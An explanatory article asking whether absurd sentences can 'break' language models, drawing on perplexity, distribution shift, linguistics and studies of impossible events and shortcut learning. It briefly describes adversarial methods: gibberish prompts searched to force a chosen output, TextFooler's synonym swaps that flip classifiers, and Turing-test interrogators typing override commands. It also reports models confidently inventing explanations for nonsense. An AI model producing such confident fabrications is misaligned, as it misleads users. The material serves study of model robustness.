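# Nonsense prompts: whether a sentence like "a giraffe under an iron sun" can break a machine-learning system

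## The example sentence and the ways a system can fail on it

A language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A common claim is that an absurd sentence like "a giraffe under an iron sun" will break a chatbot, because it only matches patterns and does not understand what it reads. The giraffe phrase has no known source and serves here as an example, though many other phrases would work as well.

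Some reputable research has made related claims. The US National Science Foundation funded a Columbia University study and announced it in *Verbal nonsense reveals limitations of AI chatbots*. The researchers gave nine language models hundreds of pairs of sentences and asked which sentence in each pair was more likely to turn up in everyday speech. A hundred people made the same judgements. Inquirer Technology's *AI models struggle to identify nonsense, says study* gives one pair as an example, "A buyer can own a genuine product also" and "One versed in circumference of highschool I rambled". GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, generally matched the human answers, and simpler models did less well.

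Those models are now obsolete, and the headline overstated what the experiment showed. A model that ranks such a pair in the wrong order has made an error about how usual a sentence is. That error doesn't show how a chatbot would respond if someone sent it the sentence about the circumference of highschool.

### Four forms of the giraffe

People who talk about nonsense prompts can mean quite different things by "nonsense". The giraffe can stand for each of them:

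- a bare statement: "A giraffe under an iron sun."
- a nonsense question: "How long can a giraffe live under an iron sun?"
- word salad: "Iron a sun under an giraffe."
- a gibberish string: "girf))un der ;;iro xqsu nn"

The bare statement is an absurd sentence, meaning a grammatical one whose words do not fit together in any ordinary situation. (It lacks a verb, but can be read as short for "there is a giraffe under an iron sun".) A friend who got it as a text message would probably write back "what?" or "is that a lyric?". It may also be poetry, where a reader could easily take "iron sun" to mean a hard grey winter light and picture the giraffe standing in bad weather. Because the statement contains no question or request, it has no correct answer, and a person or chatbot that replies with a second line of the poem has not made a mistake.

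The question is different because it is phrased as a request for a fact. It assumes that an iron sun exists, and none does. The obvious reply is pushback, which tells the asker that the question makes no sense. But someone who knows a little physics could also sensibly play along and say that iron releases no energy by fusion, so an iron sun would soon go cold and the giraffe would freeze. That reply is fine as long as it makes clear that the iron sun is hypothetical. An answer like "About fourteen years" is not, because it treats the iron sun as real.

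Word salad consists of real words in an order or combination that forms no meaningful sentence. Most people could guess the original of a six-word example and ask whether they had guessed right, but they would ask the sender of a sixty-word one to try again. A gibberish string is a sequence of characters or word fragments that is not language to a human reader. People who receive one assume it was a typing accident and say so, or don't reply. The string in the list is made up and has no known effect on any system.

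### How a language model reads a sentence

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, so "giraffe" might be one token in one model and three in another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that the software can build any word out of smaller known pieces, down to single letters if necessary, so an input never contains an unknown token. The model can therefore process even the keyboard-slip string.

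At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a language model can assign a much higher probability to "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" than to the same words shuffled. The giraffe phrase would presumably also be more probable than a shuffled version of itself.

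Older language models could break, almost literally, on a new phrase. An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word by counting how often short runs of words occurred in its training text. If that text contained "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers", the plain version of the model gives the pair a probability of zero, and any text that contains the pair also gets zero. The standard measure of how well a model fits a text then requires dividing by zero, so it can't be computed. Engineers fixed this with smoothing, which takes a little probability from the sequences that did occur and gives it to those that did not. Present-day neural models avoid the problem because their last step gives every token some probability, however small. The giraffe phrase gets a few low probabilities, and the computation continues as it would for any other text.

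That standard measure is perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1 \dots w_N$, Jurafsky and Martin define it as

$$\text{perplexity}(w_1 \dots w_N) = P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-\frac{1}{N}} = \sqrt[N]{\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})}}$$

A long text always has a smaller probability than its opening words because there are more factors to multiply. Taking the $N$th root removes the effect of length.

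Here is a worked case with made-up numbers. A text has begun with "A", and a model gives the next five tokens these probabilities: "giraffe" 0.01, "under" 0.05, "an" 0.2, "iron" 0.001, "sun" 0.002. Then

$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.001 \times 0.002 = 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

or 2 in 10 billion, and the perplexity is $(2 \times 10^{-10})^{-1/5}$, about 87. On average the uncertainty at each step was that of a choice among 87 equally likely tokens. (Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language of three colour words, all equally likely, which has a perplexity of exactly 3.) Most of the surprise sits in the last two words. Let the phrase end in "acacia tree" instead, with invented probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the perplexity falls to about 12.

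There is no perplexity above which a text counts as nonsense, because perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin trained three n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. On the same test text, the model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two had 109. These figures can't be compared with the invented 87, because perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. A high perplexity also doesn't by itself put a text out of distribution, which means unlike the training data in some sense that has to be specified.

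### From a model to a chatbot

A model fresh from this kind of training continues text. After the giraffe phrase, it might produce the next line of a poem, a photo credit, or anything else that could follow such a phrase on a web page. Developers turn it into a chatbot through instruction tuning, which trains it further on requests paired with suitable replies, and they usually then reward the outputs that raters prefer. The model now treats the phrase as a user's message and is likely to continue it with a reply. It doesn't make much sense to say that the system has answered badly until this stage.

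What a chatbot does with text it cannot understand can also depend partly on the instructions in its prompt. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, then decided which was the person. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games when its prompt gave it the persona of an introverted, slangy young internet user, and in 36% without the persona. That prompt also told the model to say it did not understand, or ask for English, when faced with a language it did not know. In the same researchers' earlier *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), speaking a language other than English had been among the strategies most common in successful games. The 2025 experiment did not isolate the effect of the language instruction.

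A common folk method for unmasking a bot is to say something weird and watch the reaction. In the 2025 games, interrogators were most often right when they did that or typed stock commands meant to override a chatbot's instructions, though few tried either. Many interrogators in the 2023 experiment also said something unusual, but apart from using foreign languages, the most successful approaches were questions about humour and human experience. In the same group's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the most successful were asking about human experience (75% correct), asking about logic and maths (78%) and flatly accusing the other party of being an AI (80%, though people may make the accusation once they have already guessed). Interrogators also chose their own strategies, so those who made odd remarks might have been right more often because they had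 better judgement, not because the remarks helped.

A prompt can expose a chatbot as a machine without breaking it. A patient, well-informed reply to "a giraffe under an iron sun" could reveal the chatbot, because a bored stranger would have sent a short, confused reply.

Jones and Bergen had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, read the transcripts of their 1,023 games and tag each game with the strategies in it. A language model that grades or labels the output of other models is called a judge model. Researchers use judge models because having people read thousands of replies is too expensive. When the test involves nonsense, however, the judge may share the weakness being tested. Jones and Bergen relied on previous studies in which GPT-4o had agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. That agreement is more reassuring for labels like "small talk" than for deciding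 whether a reply to a meaningless question was a joke or a blunder.

### What "break" can mean

The word "break" covers at least four outcomes, and people who have seen one tend to talk as if they had seen them all. The evidence for each outcome comes from different experiments on different inputs. Whether any of that evidence shows a lack of understanding is a separate question.

Output can degenerate into repetition, irrelevance or abuse. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI-safety research, Rumbelow and Watkins described a set of anomalous tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail strangely. One symptom was that the model insulted Watkins. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's output vary from run to run at a setting that should have produced the same text every time. *Electric sheep*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discusses the odd passages that Google Translate produced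 when users fed it meaningless letter sequences over and over. Both cases are poor evidence about the giraffe sentence because they involve earlier systems and, more importantly, because neither trigger was an absurd sentence.

A system can also fail by giving a fluent, confident answer to a question that has no answer. "About fourteen years" is an example, and nothing in its wording shows that it is baseless. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, publicly failed in this way when they offered definitions of nonsense phrases. A spokesperson told the Daily Dot that for "nonsensical or 'false premise' searches" the company's systems try to find the most relevant results in the limited web content available. That is a reasonable enough description of a search engine, but the spokesperson did not mention any step at which the system checks whether the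 phrase means anything.

The giraffe sentence can also make a system fail at an unrelated task. Adding it to the middle of a school arithmetic problem doesn't change the right answer, so if a model solves the problem without the sentence and fails with it, there is reason to suspect the sentence. The comparison is essential because a wrong answer alone may only mean that the problem was hard. A single comparison also proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

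Finally, whoever chose the prompt may also have chosen the output. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, studied gibberish prompts that make a model produce a particular text selected in advance, and found that success depended on the length and perplexity of that target text. Prompts like these are adversarial inputs, meaning that somebody chose or searched for them because they make a system fail. The output may look normal, but the system has failed because an outsider decided what it would produce. The giraffe phrase is not adversarial in this sense unless someone tried many phrases and kept it because it worked. A successful search shows that harmful strings exist among an enormous number of possible ones, but it gives little evidence of how likely the next silly sentence a person thinks up is to be harmful.

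## Absurd, unlikely and out of distribution

Someone who expects the giraffe phrase to defeat a chatbot may be thinking that it makes no sense, that nobody would write it, or that the training data contained nothing like it. Those are separate claims: that the phrase is absurd, that it is unlikely (meaning that its perplexity is high for a given model), and that it is out of distribution. Each property can occur without the other two:

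| Text | Absurd | Unlikely | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tallinn lies slightly farther north than Kirkwall." | no | yes | no |
| "The dish ran away with the spoon." | yes | no | no |
| "The cat sat on the mat." printed 300 times in a row | no | no | yes |

The entries assume a model trained on books and newspapers. The Tallinn sentence is true and resembles many sentences in geography books, but its last word is surprising because hardly anyone has a reason to compare the capital of Estonia with the main town of Orkney. The nursery rhyme describes something impossible, but many books have printed its words. With the 300 cats, a language model will typically predict each further word with near certainty after a few copies, so perplexity is very low even though no newspaper has run such an article.

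"Unlikely" can also describe the event instead of the wording, and the likelihood of one doesn't closely match the likelihood of the other. People blink all day but write about it far less than they write about murder. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, point out that how often texts report an event is not a reliable guide to how often it happens.

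### Chomsky's sentence and its reversal

The best-known absurd sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", appears in the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957). Chomsky compared it with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". English speakers recognize at once that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky assumed, reasonably at the time, that neither had ever occurred in English discourse. He concluded that any statistical model would have to rule both out as equally "remote" from English, and therefore that grammar cannot be a matter of probability.

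This is correct for a model that only counts. The plain n-gram model described earlier, without smoothing, gives both strings a probability of zero. It stops being correct once a model can generalise to pairs of words it has no record of. One way to do that is to predict through classes of words. If $v$ is the previous word, $w$ the next one and $c$ a class, then

$$P(w \mid v) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid v)\, P(w \mid c)$$

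A newspaper may never have printed "green ideas", but it has printed thousands of adjectives followed by plural nouns. A model that groups words into classes can therefore treat a plural noun as probable after "green", and give "ideas" some probability as a member of that class. A program can estimate the classes from the text, so nobody has to label them by hand.

In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model of word sequences to newspaper text. It made Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order, an average factor of about 11.5 per word. Both strings still had very small probabilities, and a comparison of one pair doesn't show that every grammatical sentence is more probable than every ungrammatical one. The ungrammatical "He don't know", for example, is presumably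 far more probable than Chomsky's sentence.

*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) calls Chomsky's claim that the two strings are equally remote from English clearly false, since most language models assign a higher probability to the grammatical one, but it defends what he meant. His "statistical model" was a caricature of a theory of learning, in which a person knows only the sentences they have heard. He meant that probabilities can't separate the two strings without some theory of how to get from heard sentences to unheard ones. Word classes are a small theory of that kind, so on this reading Pereira's ratio refutes Chomsky's wording more than his intended point.

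The original sentence is no longer a good test of a model, because so many textbooks and web pages quote it that a present-day model could easily complete it from memory. Researchers need new examples, and these also suggest that grammar and sense are separable. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes were fitted to plausible sentences only, then tested on implausible ones, in which the verbs had subjects or objects of the wrong kind. Mean accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences fell by only 1.06 percentage points, and the largest fall for any model was 4.34. If the probes had been responding to anything wrong with a sentence, they should have done much worse, because every implausible sentence had something wrong with it.

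### Does a category mistake mean anything?

Philosophers call a sentence like Chomsky's a category mistake because it ascribes to a thing a property that things of that kind can neither have nor lack. Ideas, for example, are not the sort of thing that has a colour. Philosophers have long disputed whether such sentences are meaningless. Bertrand Russell offered "Quadruplicity drinks procrastination" in 1940 as an example of grammatical nonsense. W. V. Quine objected that it is false, since quadruplicity doesn't drink anything and a sentence that isn't true is false.

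The dispute affects what counts as a mistake by a chatbot. If the sentence is meaningless, a chatbot that fails to understand it has missed nothing. If it is false, the right answer to "Does quadruplicity drink procrastination?" is "no".

One reason to think Russell's sentence "quadruplicity drinks procrastination" is meaningless is that its denial sounds about as odd. Someone who says that quadruplicity does not drink procrastination seems to suggest that it drinks something else. But a translator can put the sentence into French and a bilingual reader can check the result, which would be strange if it had no meaning. "Ann dreamed that the number two was green" could also be a true report of a dream, and it is hard to see how it could be true if "the number two was green" meant nothing.

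A position between the two is that category mistakes have meanings but are defective because they assume something false. "Have you stopped smoking?" is defective in this way when the person asked has never smoked. This view fits nonsense questions well. A person who replies that there is no iron sun has understood the question well enough to find its false assumption, so pushback would be evidence of understanding.

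For the psychology experiment in *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 opening phrases and gave each four endings. "Chilling a drink using" could end in "ice" (probable), "snow" (improbable), "fire" (impossible) or "yesterday" (which they call inconceivable, because such an event could not happen in any imaginable world). They asked 149 people to classify the events, with "nonsense" as the label for the last category. People chose the intended label for 96% of the probable events, 55% of the improbable, 63% of the impossible and 83% of the inconceivable. The boundary between impossible and inconceivable was somewhat unclear, since 24% of the responses to impossible events were "nonsense".

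Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. Probable events averaged 92.2 and improbable ones 45.6. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, which is not a reliable difference. So although people distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones quite well, they can't be doing it by judging which are less likely. Hu and colleagues compare one possible explanation to a type error in programming, where a program stops because it was given a word where it needs a number. They leave open whether the mind does anything similar, since the difference between impossible and inconceivable events might still be one of degree on some other scale.

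By these categories, the giraffe phrase is a fairly mild case. Iron is a material and suns are physical objects, so an iron sun is impossible, or at least unheard of, like chilling a drink with fire, rather than inconceivable, like "a giraffe under a Wednesday".

The same researchers then measured how unexpected the endings were to five neural language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In every one, average surprise rose in the order probable, improbable, impossible, inconceivable. An n-gram model built on 2.6 trillion tokens, the strongest counting model available, did not separate the four. Raw counting is therefore an unlikely explanation for the neural models' results, although they too had learned only from text. The neural models' probabilities varied widely among impossible and inconceivable events, whereas people put nearly all of those close to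 zero.

### Context can make nonsense readable

In 1985 a competition at Stanford University invited people to make sense of Chomsky's sentence in no more than 100 words of prose or 14 lines of verse. One entry described flower bulbs that look dull and dormant in winter soil but are preparing the green growth of next spring. Listeners may find a meaning for nonsense in a similar way without noticing, or they may ignore it. Bruno Galantucci's group at Yeshiva University had speakers slip the sentence into ordinary conversations and questioned their partners afterwards. The researchers concluded that people tend to be insensitive to whether a conversation is coherent.

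In a 2006 Dutch-language study, the psychologists Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum measured the effect of context. Participants read short stories, including one about a peanut that dances, smiles and sings about a girl he has just met. The story ended with either "the peanut was in love" or "the peanut was salted". The researchers recorded the N400, a brain response that is larger when a word is harder to anticipate. Without context, "salted" is much more expected than "in love", but after the story, "in love" produced the smaller N400. Nieuwland and van Berkum proposed that readers had come to think of the peanut as an animate being.

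*Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2023) tested six Dutch language models on the 60 original story frames. Given only the last sentence, all six models assigned lower surprisal to everyday endings such as "salted". When the absurd story came first, this preference disappeared in four models and reversed in the other two, both Dutch versions of GPT-2. All six models were small by present standards.

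Michaelov and colleagues also tried a much cruder method. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts, and measured how close each ending was to the average of all the words before it. This method doesn't record who did what to whom, yet two of three sets of vectors still showed the full reversal. "In love" may score higher simply because the story contains words like "singing", "crazy" and "cute". The result therefore weakens the case that the models had revised their picture of the peanut, and it weakens the case for a mental picture in the human readers about as much.

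Newer models can also invent the story themselves. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five research collections of deliberately odd, implausible or meaningless sentences. They had two fairly small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, describe a situation in which each sentence would make sense. They then paid people to rate the sentences from 1 to 7 with and without that description. The average rating rose from just under 4 to about 5.4 with the description. Raters judged 45.5% of the sentences purely nonsensical on their own and 24.5% in context, though agreement between raters was weak. Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest score until Llama described flashes of lightning that make the figures in a portrait seem to run, but no description helped "The posterity conducts the origin."

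Some of the explanations the models gave to make sense of the sentences were false. One model said "Small bush wins no more" was a common saying in poker, but Olsen and Padó could find no trace of it online. The models also rated sentences without context as more nonsensical than people did. One would expect the opposite if the models couldn't recognize nonsense. The difference may partly reflect the set-up, since the human raters saw contexts throughout and might have started to imagine their own.

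### Impossible events and merely unlikely ones

A system that has learned something about the world should be able to tell impossible events from unlikely ones. The earlier evidence was more encouraging for impossible events than for unlikely ones. Kauf and colleagues tested five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so a model can't succeed by noting which words are present. A model got a pair right if it gave the sensible version the higher probability, and the five models got between 93% and 98% right. On pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where the odd version is possible, they got between 74% and 84%.

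People scored 100% and 95% on the same pairs. The 100% slightly overstates their accuracy, because the researchers had kept only participants who rated the sensible sentences clearly higher in pairs like the laptop one. Even so, people's 5-point drop between the two sets is much smaller than the models' average drop of 18 points.

In earlier tests, the possible sentence was nearly always also the typical one, so a model could do well by favouring the typical. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) instead paired an impossible sentence with one that was possible but odd. In the hardest pairs, the impossible word also fit the topic and the possible word did not. One such pair set the impossible "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" against the possible "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". All 35 models they tested performed at or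 below chance on the hardest pairs, and the larger models were often worse than the smaller ones.

That apparently severe failure is specific to one measurement. The researchers compared the probabilities that base models, which have had no training as chatbots, assign to sentences. The probability of a sentence depends on a lot besides whether the event could happen. The word "brake" is more common than "explorer" in text about parking tickets, and a model built to predict text should reflect that.

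So the question becomes whether the distinction exists somewhere inside the model, even when the output probabilities blur it. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for it in the internal states. A model represents a sentence at each stage of its processing as a long list of numbers, $h(x)$. For pairs of sentences that differ only in category, say an improbable $x_i^{+}$ and an impossible $x_i^{-}$, they subtracted one list from the other and averaged over $n$ pairs:

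$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right]$$

The result is a direction in the model's internal space. To classify a new pair, they compared $h(x) \cdot \bar{v}$ for the two sentences to see which lay farther along it. They found the directions with the sentences from *Shades of Zero* and tested them on other collections, including adversarial pairs from the psychological study that had supplied the parking-ticket sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability, and sometimes much better. They also did at least as well on the adversarial pairs alone. The results were much less clear in smaller models.

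One of their comparisons uses Google's Gemma 2 9B to predict what percentage of people would call an event possible. For "Someone is about to clean a cloud", 5% of people did. The estimate from the internal directions was 9%, and the estimate from sentence probability was 57%. For staying awake for five years, the human figure was again 5%, the internal directions gave 25%, and sentence probability gave 60%.

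Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that pushing a model's internal state along one of these directions changes what it writes, which would mean that the directions are not just a by-product. The most likely explanation for this and the parking-ticket result is that mid-sized models from 2024 already carried information about whether an event is possible, and that their word predictions mixed this information with topic and typicality. Nobody has shown that models handle every absurd sentence this way. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 prompts that included contradictions and paradoxes. The model called 58 of them paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones, yet a probe of its internal states separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. The study is small, and because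 all its coherent statements were also the controls, the probe may have detected some other feature of how Lee wrote them.

### What "out of distribution" means

None of this yet bears on whether absurd sentences are unlike the training data. To define that, statisticians imagine that the training examples are draws from a probability distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ the right response. Nobody can write this distribution down. It stands for whatever mixture of websites, books and people produced the data. A distribution shift has occurred when the examples a system meets in use come from a different distribution:

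$$p_{\text{use}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x, y)$$

Since $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, either factor can change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right responses to them stay the same, as when a spam filter trained on business email starts to receive messages between teenagers. In concept shift, the right response to the same input changes, as when an election changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" If the giraffe phrase involves a shift at all, it is covariate shift.

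Strictly, these definitions apply to sources of text and not to single texts. A monkey at a keyboard could type a perfectly ordinary sentence. To call one text $x$ out of distribution, one has to say what else it might have come from. If $q$ is the alternative source, the evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

and a large value means that the other source explains the text much better. One also has to say which features of the text count. Almost every sentence of any length is new as an exact string, including most of the sentences in this morning's newspapers, so novelty in that sense can't be what people are worried about.

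Flagging text to which the model assigns low probability (high perplexity), without considering the alternative source, is a workable way to catch gibberish strings. As a general test, it would produce both false positives, such as the Tallinn sentence, and false negatives, such as the 300 cats.

Even the most probable sequence can be atypical. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has a probability of $0.9^{90} \times 0.1^{10}$, which is about 3.5 billion times smaller, but there are so many such sequences that one of them turns up in 13% of runs. A report of 100 heads should therefore arouse suspicion, even though no other sequence is as probable. Similarly, a text that repeats the same sentence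 300 times can be highly probable and still be atypical.

A better test asks whether a text is about as surprising as texts from that source usually are, and flags it if it is much more or much less so. Measured in bits, the average surprise of a toss of this coin is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

The test catches a run of 100 heads, which scores 0.15. It misses a run of 90 heads followed by 10 tails, which is plainly abnormal but scores exactly the same as a normal run, because the average doesn't depend on order. The test could also miss absurd sentences, since a few surprising words barely change the average of a long, otherwise predictable text. The parking-ticket pairs are a worse problem for any such test, because the models gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time.

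Another idea is to use a classifier's confidence, on the theory that a system should be unsure about inputs unlike its training data. Take a program that sorts headlines into sport and finance. It adds up a score for each and converts the difference $d$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{sport}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The probabilities of sport and finance have to add up to 1, so there is none left over for "neither". If each "goal" adds 2 to the difference between the sport and finance scores, a headline with one "goal" and no other word that affects the difference is classified as sport with 88% confidence. "Goal goal goal goal" is classified as sport with 99.97% confidence. The second text is less like anything a newspaper would print, but the confidence is higher because it measures only how far the text is from the line between sport and finance, not how far it is from headlines in general.

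### Is the giraffe out of distribution?

For a program trained only on financial headlines, the giraffe phrase is clearly out of distribution. The case is weak for a large language model. Lepori and colleagues note that the internet contains innumerable pages about fantastical universes, as well as complete nonsense, and they mention the collected lyrics of the Beatles. A model trained on the internet has learned from surrealist poems, children's books, dream diaries, jokes and song lyrics. Although the exact wording of "a giraffe under an iron sun" is new, it is a rather ordinary line of verse. Olsen and Padó's experiment also supports this view, since the situations that Phi and Llama generated for odd sentences were often fantasy stories, metaphors, art installations or children's games, where such language is common.

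A better argument for calling the sentence unusual is that most instruction-tuning examples probably don't consist of one line of imagery with no request or explanation. If so, the prompt is unusual because it lacks a request. "The meeting room on the second floor" would be just as unusual for the same reason, and nobody expects that phrase to break a chatbot.

Even a text that really is out of distribution need not cause a failure. Training produces low average error over the training distribution. If one training example in 10,000 belongs to some rare type, a system could get every example of that type wrong and its overall error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, so a good average doesn't guarantee good results on the rare type. The system may still handle that type correctly, depending on what it learned from the other 9,999 examples. A program that has learned how to carry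 digits can add two numbers that nobody has added before, and Pereira's model ranked two strings correctly although neither had appeared in its training data.

Models can also fail on input that looks familiar. The parking-ticket sentences are short, plain English about an everyday nuisance, but 35 models ranked them no better than chance.

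## Shortcuts: why a system can give a confident answer to meaningless text

Suppose somebody feeds "a giraffe under an iron sun" to a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Like the headline sorter described earlier, the program cannot answer "neither". It has learned which features of reviews go with good and bad opinions, and it applies those associations to any text. If it associates "sun" with good opinions, it can label the phrase positive.

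Such a feature is a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in training, and the system uses it in place of the meaning. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a shortcut, because test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so the shortcut works on both. To expose one, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the meaning, or destroy the meaning while keeping the shortcut.

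The first kind of test checks whether a system changes its answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Schneier on Security's *Fooling NLP Systems Through Word Swapping* (2020) describes an MIT program called TextFooler, which finds the words that matter most to a classifier and replaces them with synonyms. One review described characters in "impossibly contrived situations". Changing this to "impossibly engineered circumstances", along with one other small swap, changed the classifier's reading of the review. The attack made Google's BERT five to seven times worse at telling positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. These tests are only fair if the meaning stays the same, and one reader of the blog objected that "engineered" doesn't mean "contrived". MIT LIDS's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* describes a later MIT method that uses a second language model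 to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

A system can also make the opposite error and keep its answer when the text has lost its meaning. This is the error that matters for nonsense prompts. Making a system less sensitive to wording in general won't fix both errors, because a system that ignores every change of wording will also ignore the changes that destroy the meaning.

### Noise with a label

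*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), the best-known early demonstration, tested two image classifiers, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each category, an evolutionary algorithm made random changes to an image, kept the new version if the classifier gave it a higher score for that category, and repeated this over thousands of generations.

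Fewer than 50 generations of breeding produced static that the digit classifier labelled as a particular digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The photograph classifier was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the categories was only 21.59%, although 45 categories had an image that scored 99% or more. A second method, which built images from regular shapes and repeated patterns, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

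The patterned images show which features the classifier was using. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, but neither had the overall shape of the object. When the researchers deleted some copies of a repeated element, confidence often dropped a little. Extra stitching had therefore counted as extra evidence of a baseball, much as each extra "goal" had counted as evidence of sport in the headline sorter.

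Nguyen and colleagues favor the explanation that a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$, but learns nothing about $p(x)$, the probability of encountering that image. It divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per label, and most of each region lies far from any real photograph. A model that also estimated $p(x)$ could lower its confidence when an image was improbable. This would probably help with static, but it would help less with text, because low probability is not a reliable sign of nonsense.

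The researchers also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. This didn't help the digit classifier. After 15 rounds of retraining, the breeding program still found new images that it classified with 99.99% confidence. For the photograph classifier, one round reduced the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

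All these images are adversarial inputs, so they don't show how a classifier treats static that wasn't evolved to fool it. Meaningless images can also be made by removing most of an ordinary one. *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, an annotated reading list, mentions work by Brandon Carter and colleagues, who masked more than 90% of each ordinary training image. Standard networks still classified the few scattered pixels that remained with high confidence.

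### Questions cut down to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, did something comparable with text. They started from a question that a model had answered and removed its words one at a time, always choosing the word that seemed to matter least. They defined the importance of a word in a text $\mathbf{x}$ as the confidence that the model loses without it:

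$$\text{importance of word } i = f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) - f(y \mid \text{the same text without word } i)$$

Here $y$ is the model's original answer and $f$ is the probability the model gives it. The deletions continue as long as the answer stays the same. Feng and colleagues also used a version that tries several orders of deletion at once, to find the shortest text that still gives the same answer.

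One of the three tasks was reading comprehension, in which the model answers a question by marking words in a paragraph. In one paragraph, John Jacob Astor gives Nikola Tesla money for a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When Feng and colleagues shortened the question to the single word "did", the model still chose "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

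The example is less mysterious because the model still had the paragraph and had to mark some part of it. What Tesla did with the money is a likely thing to ask about, so a person told to guess which phrase an examiner had in mind might choose the same one. But the person would know it was a guess and would not become more confident after losing the question.

In another example, the paragraph gives the practice grounds of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos", which the model treated as the least important. After that, nobody could tell which team the question was about. The model kept giving the Broncos' ground, with confidence around 0.9, as more words were removed, until only "Where did practice Super?" was left. Presumably it was matching "where" and "practice"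 to the part of the paragraph that says the Broncos "practiced at" Stanford University.

The other two tasks were answering questions about pictures and judging pairs of sentences. In the sentence task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers could cut both the reading questions and the picture questions to an average of 2.3 words, and the hypotheses to an average of 1.5.

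They then gave the shortened texts to crowd workers, whose score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on the reading questions and from 76% to 41% on the picture questions. On the sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 76% to 28% where the hypothesis followed from the premise, from 76% to 61% where it contradicted it, and only from 55% to 53% where it did neither. Accuracy with the shortened hypotheses averaged 47% across the three groups, compared with 33% for random guessing, so the shortened hypotheses evidently still carried some information.

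Some shortened texts still carry enough meaning for a model to classify them correctly. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Annealing Genetic-based Preposition Substitution for Text Rubbish Example Generation* (2023), point out that the same method reduces the review "A fascinating and fun film" to "fascinating", which is still positive.

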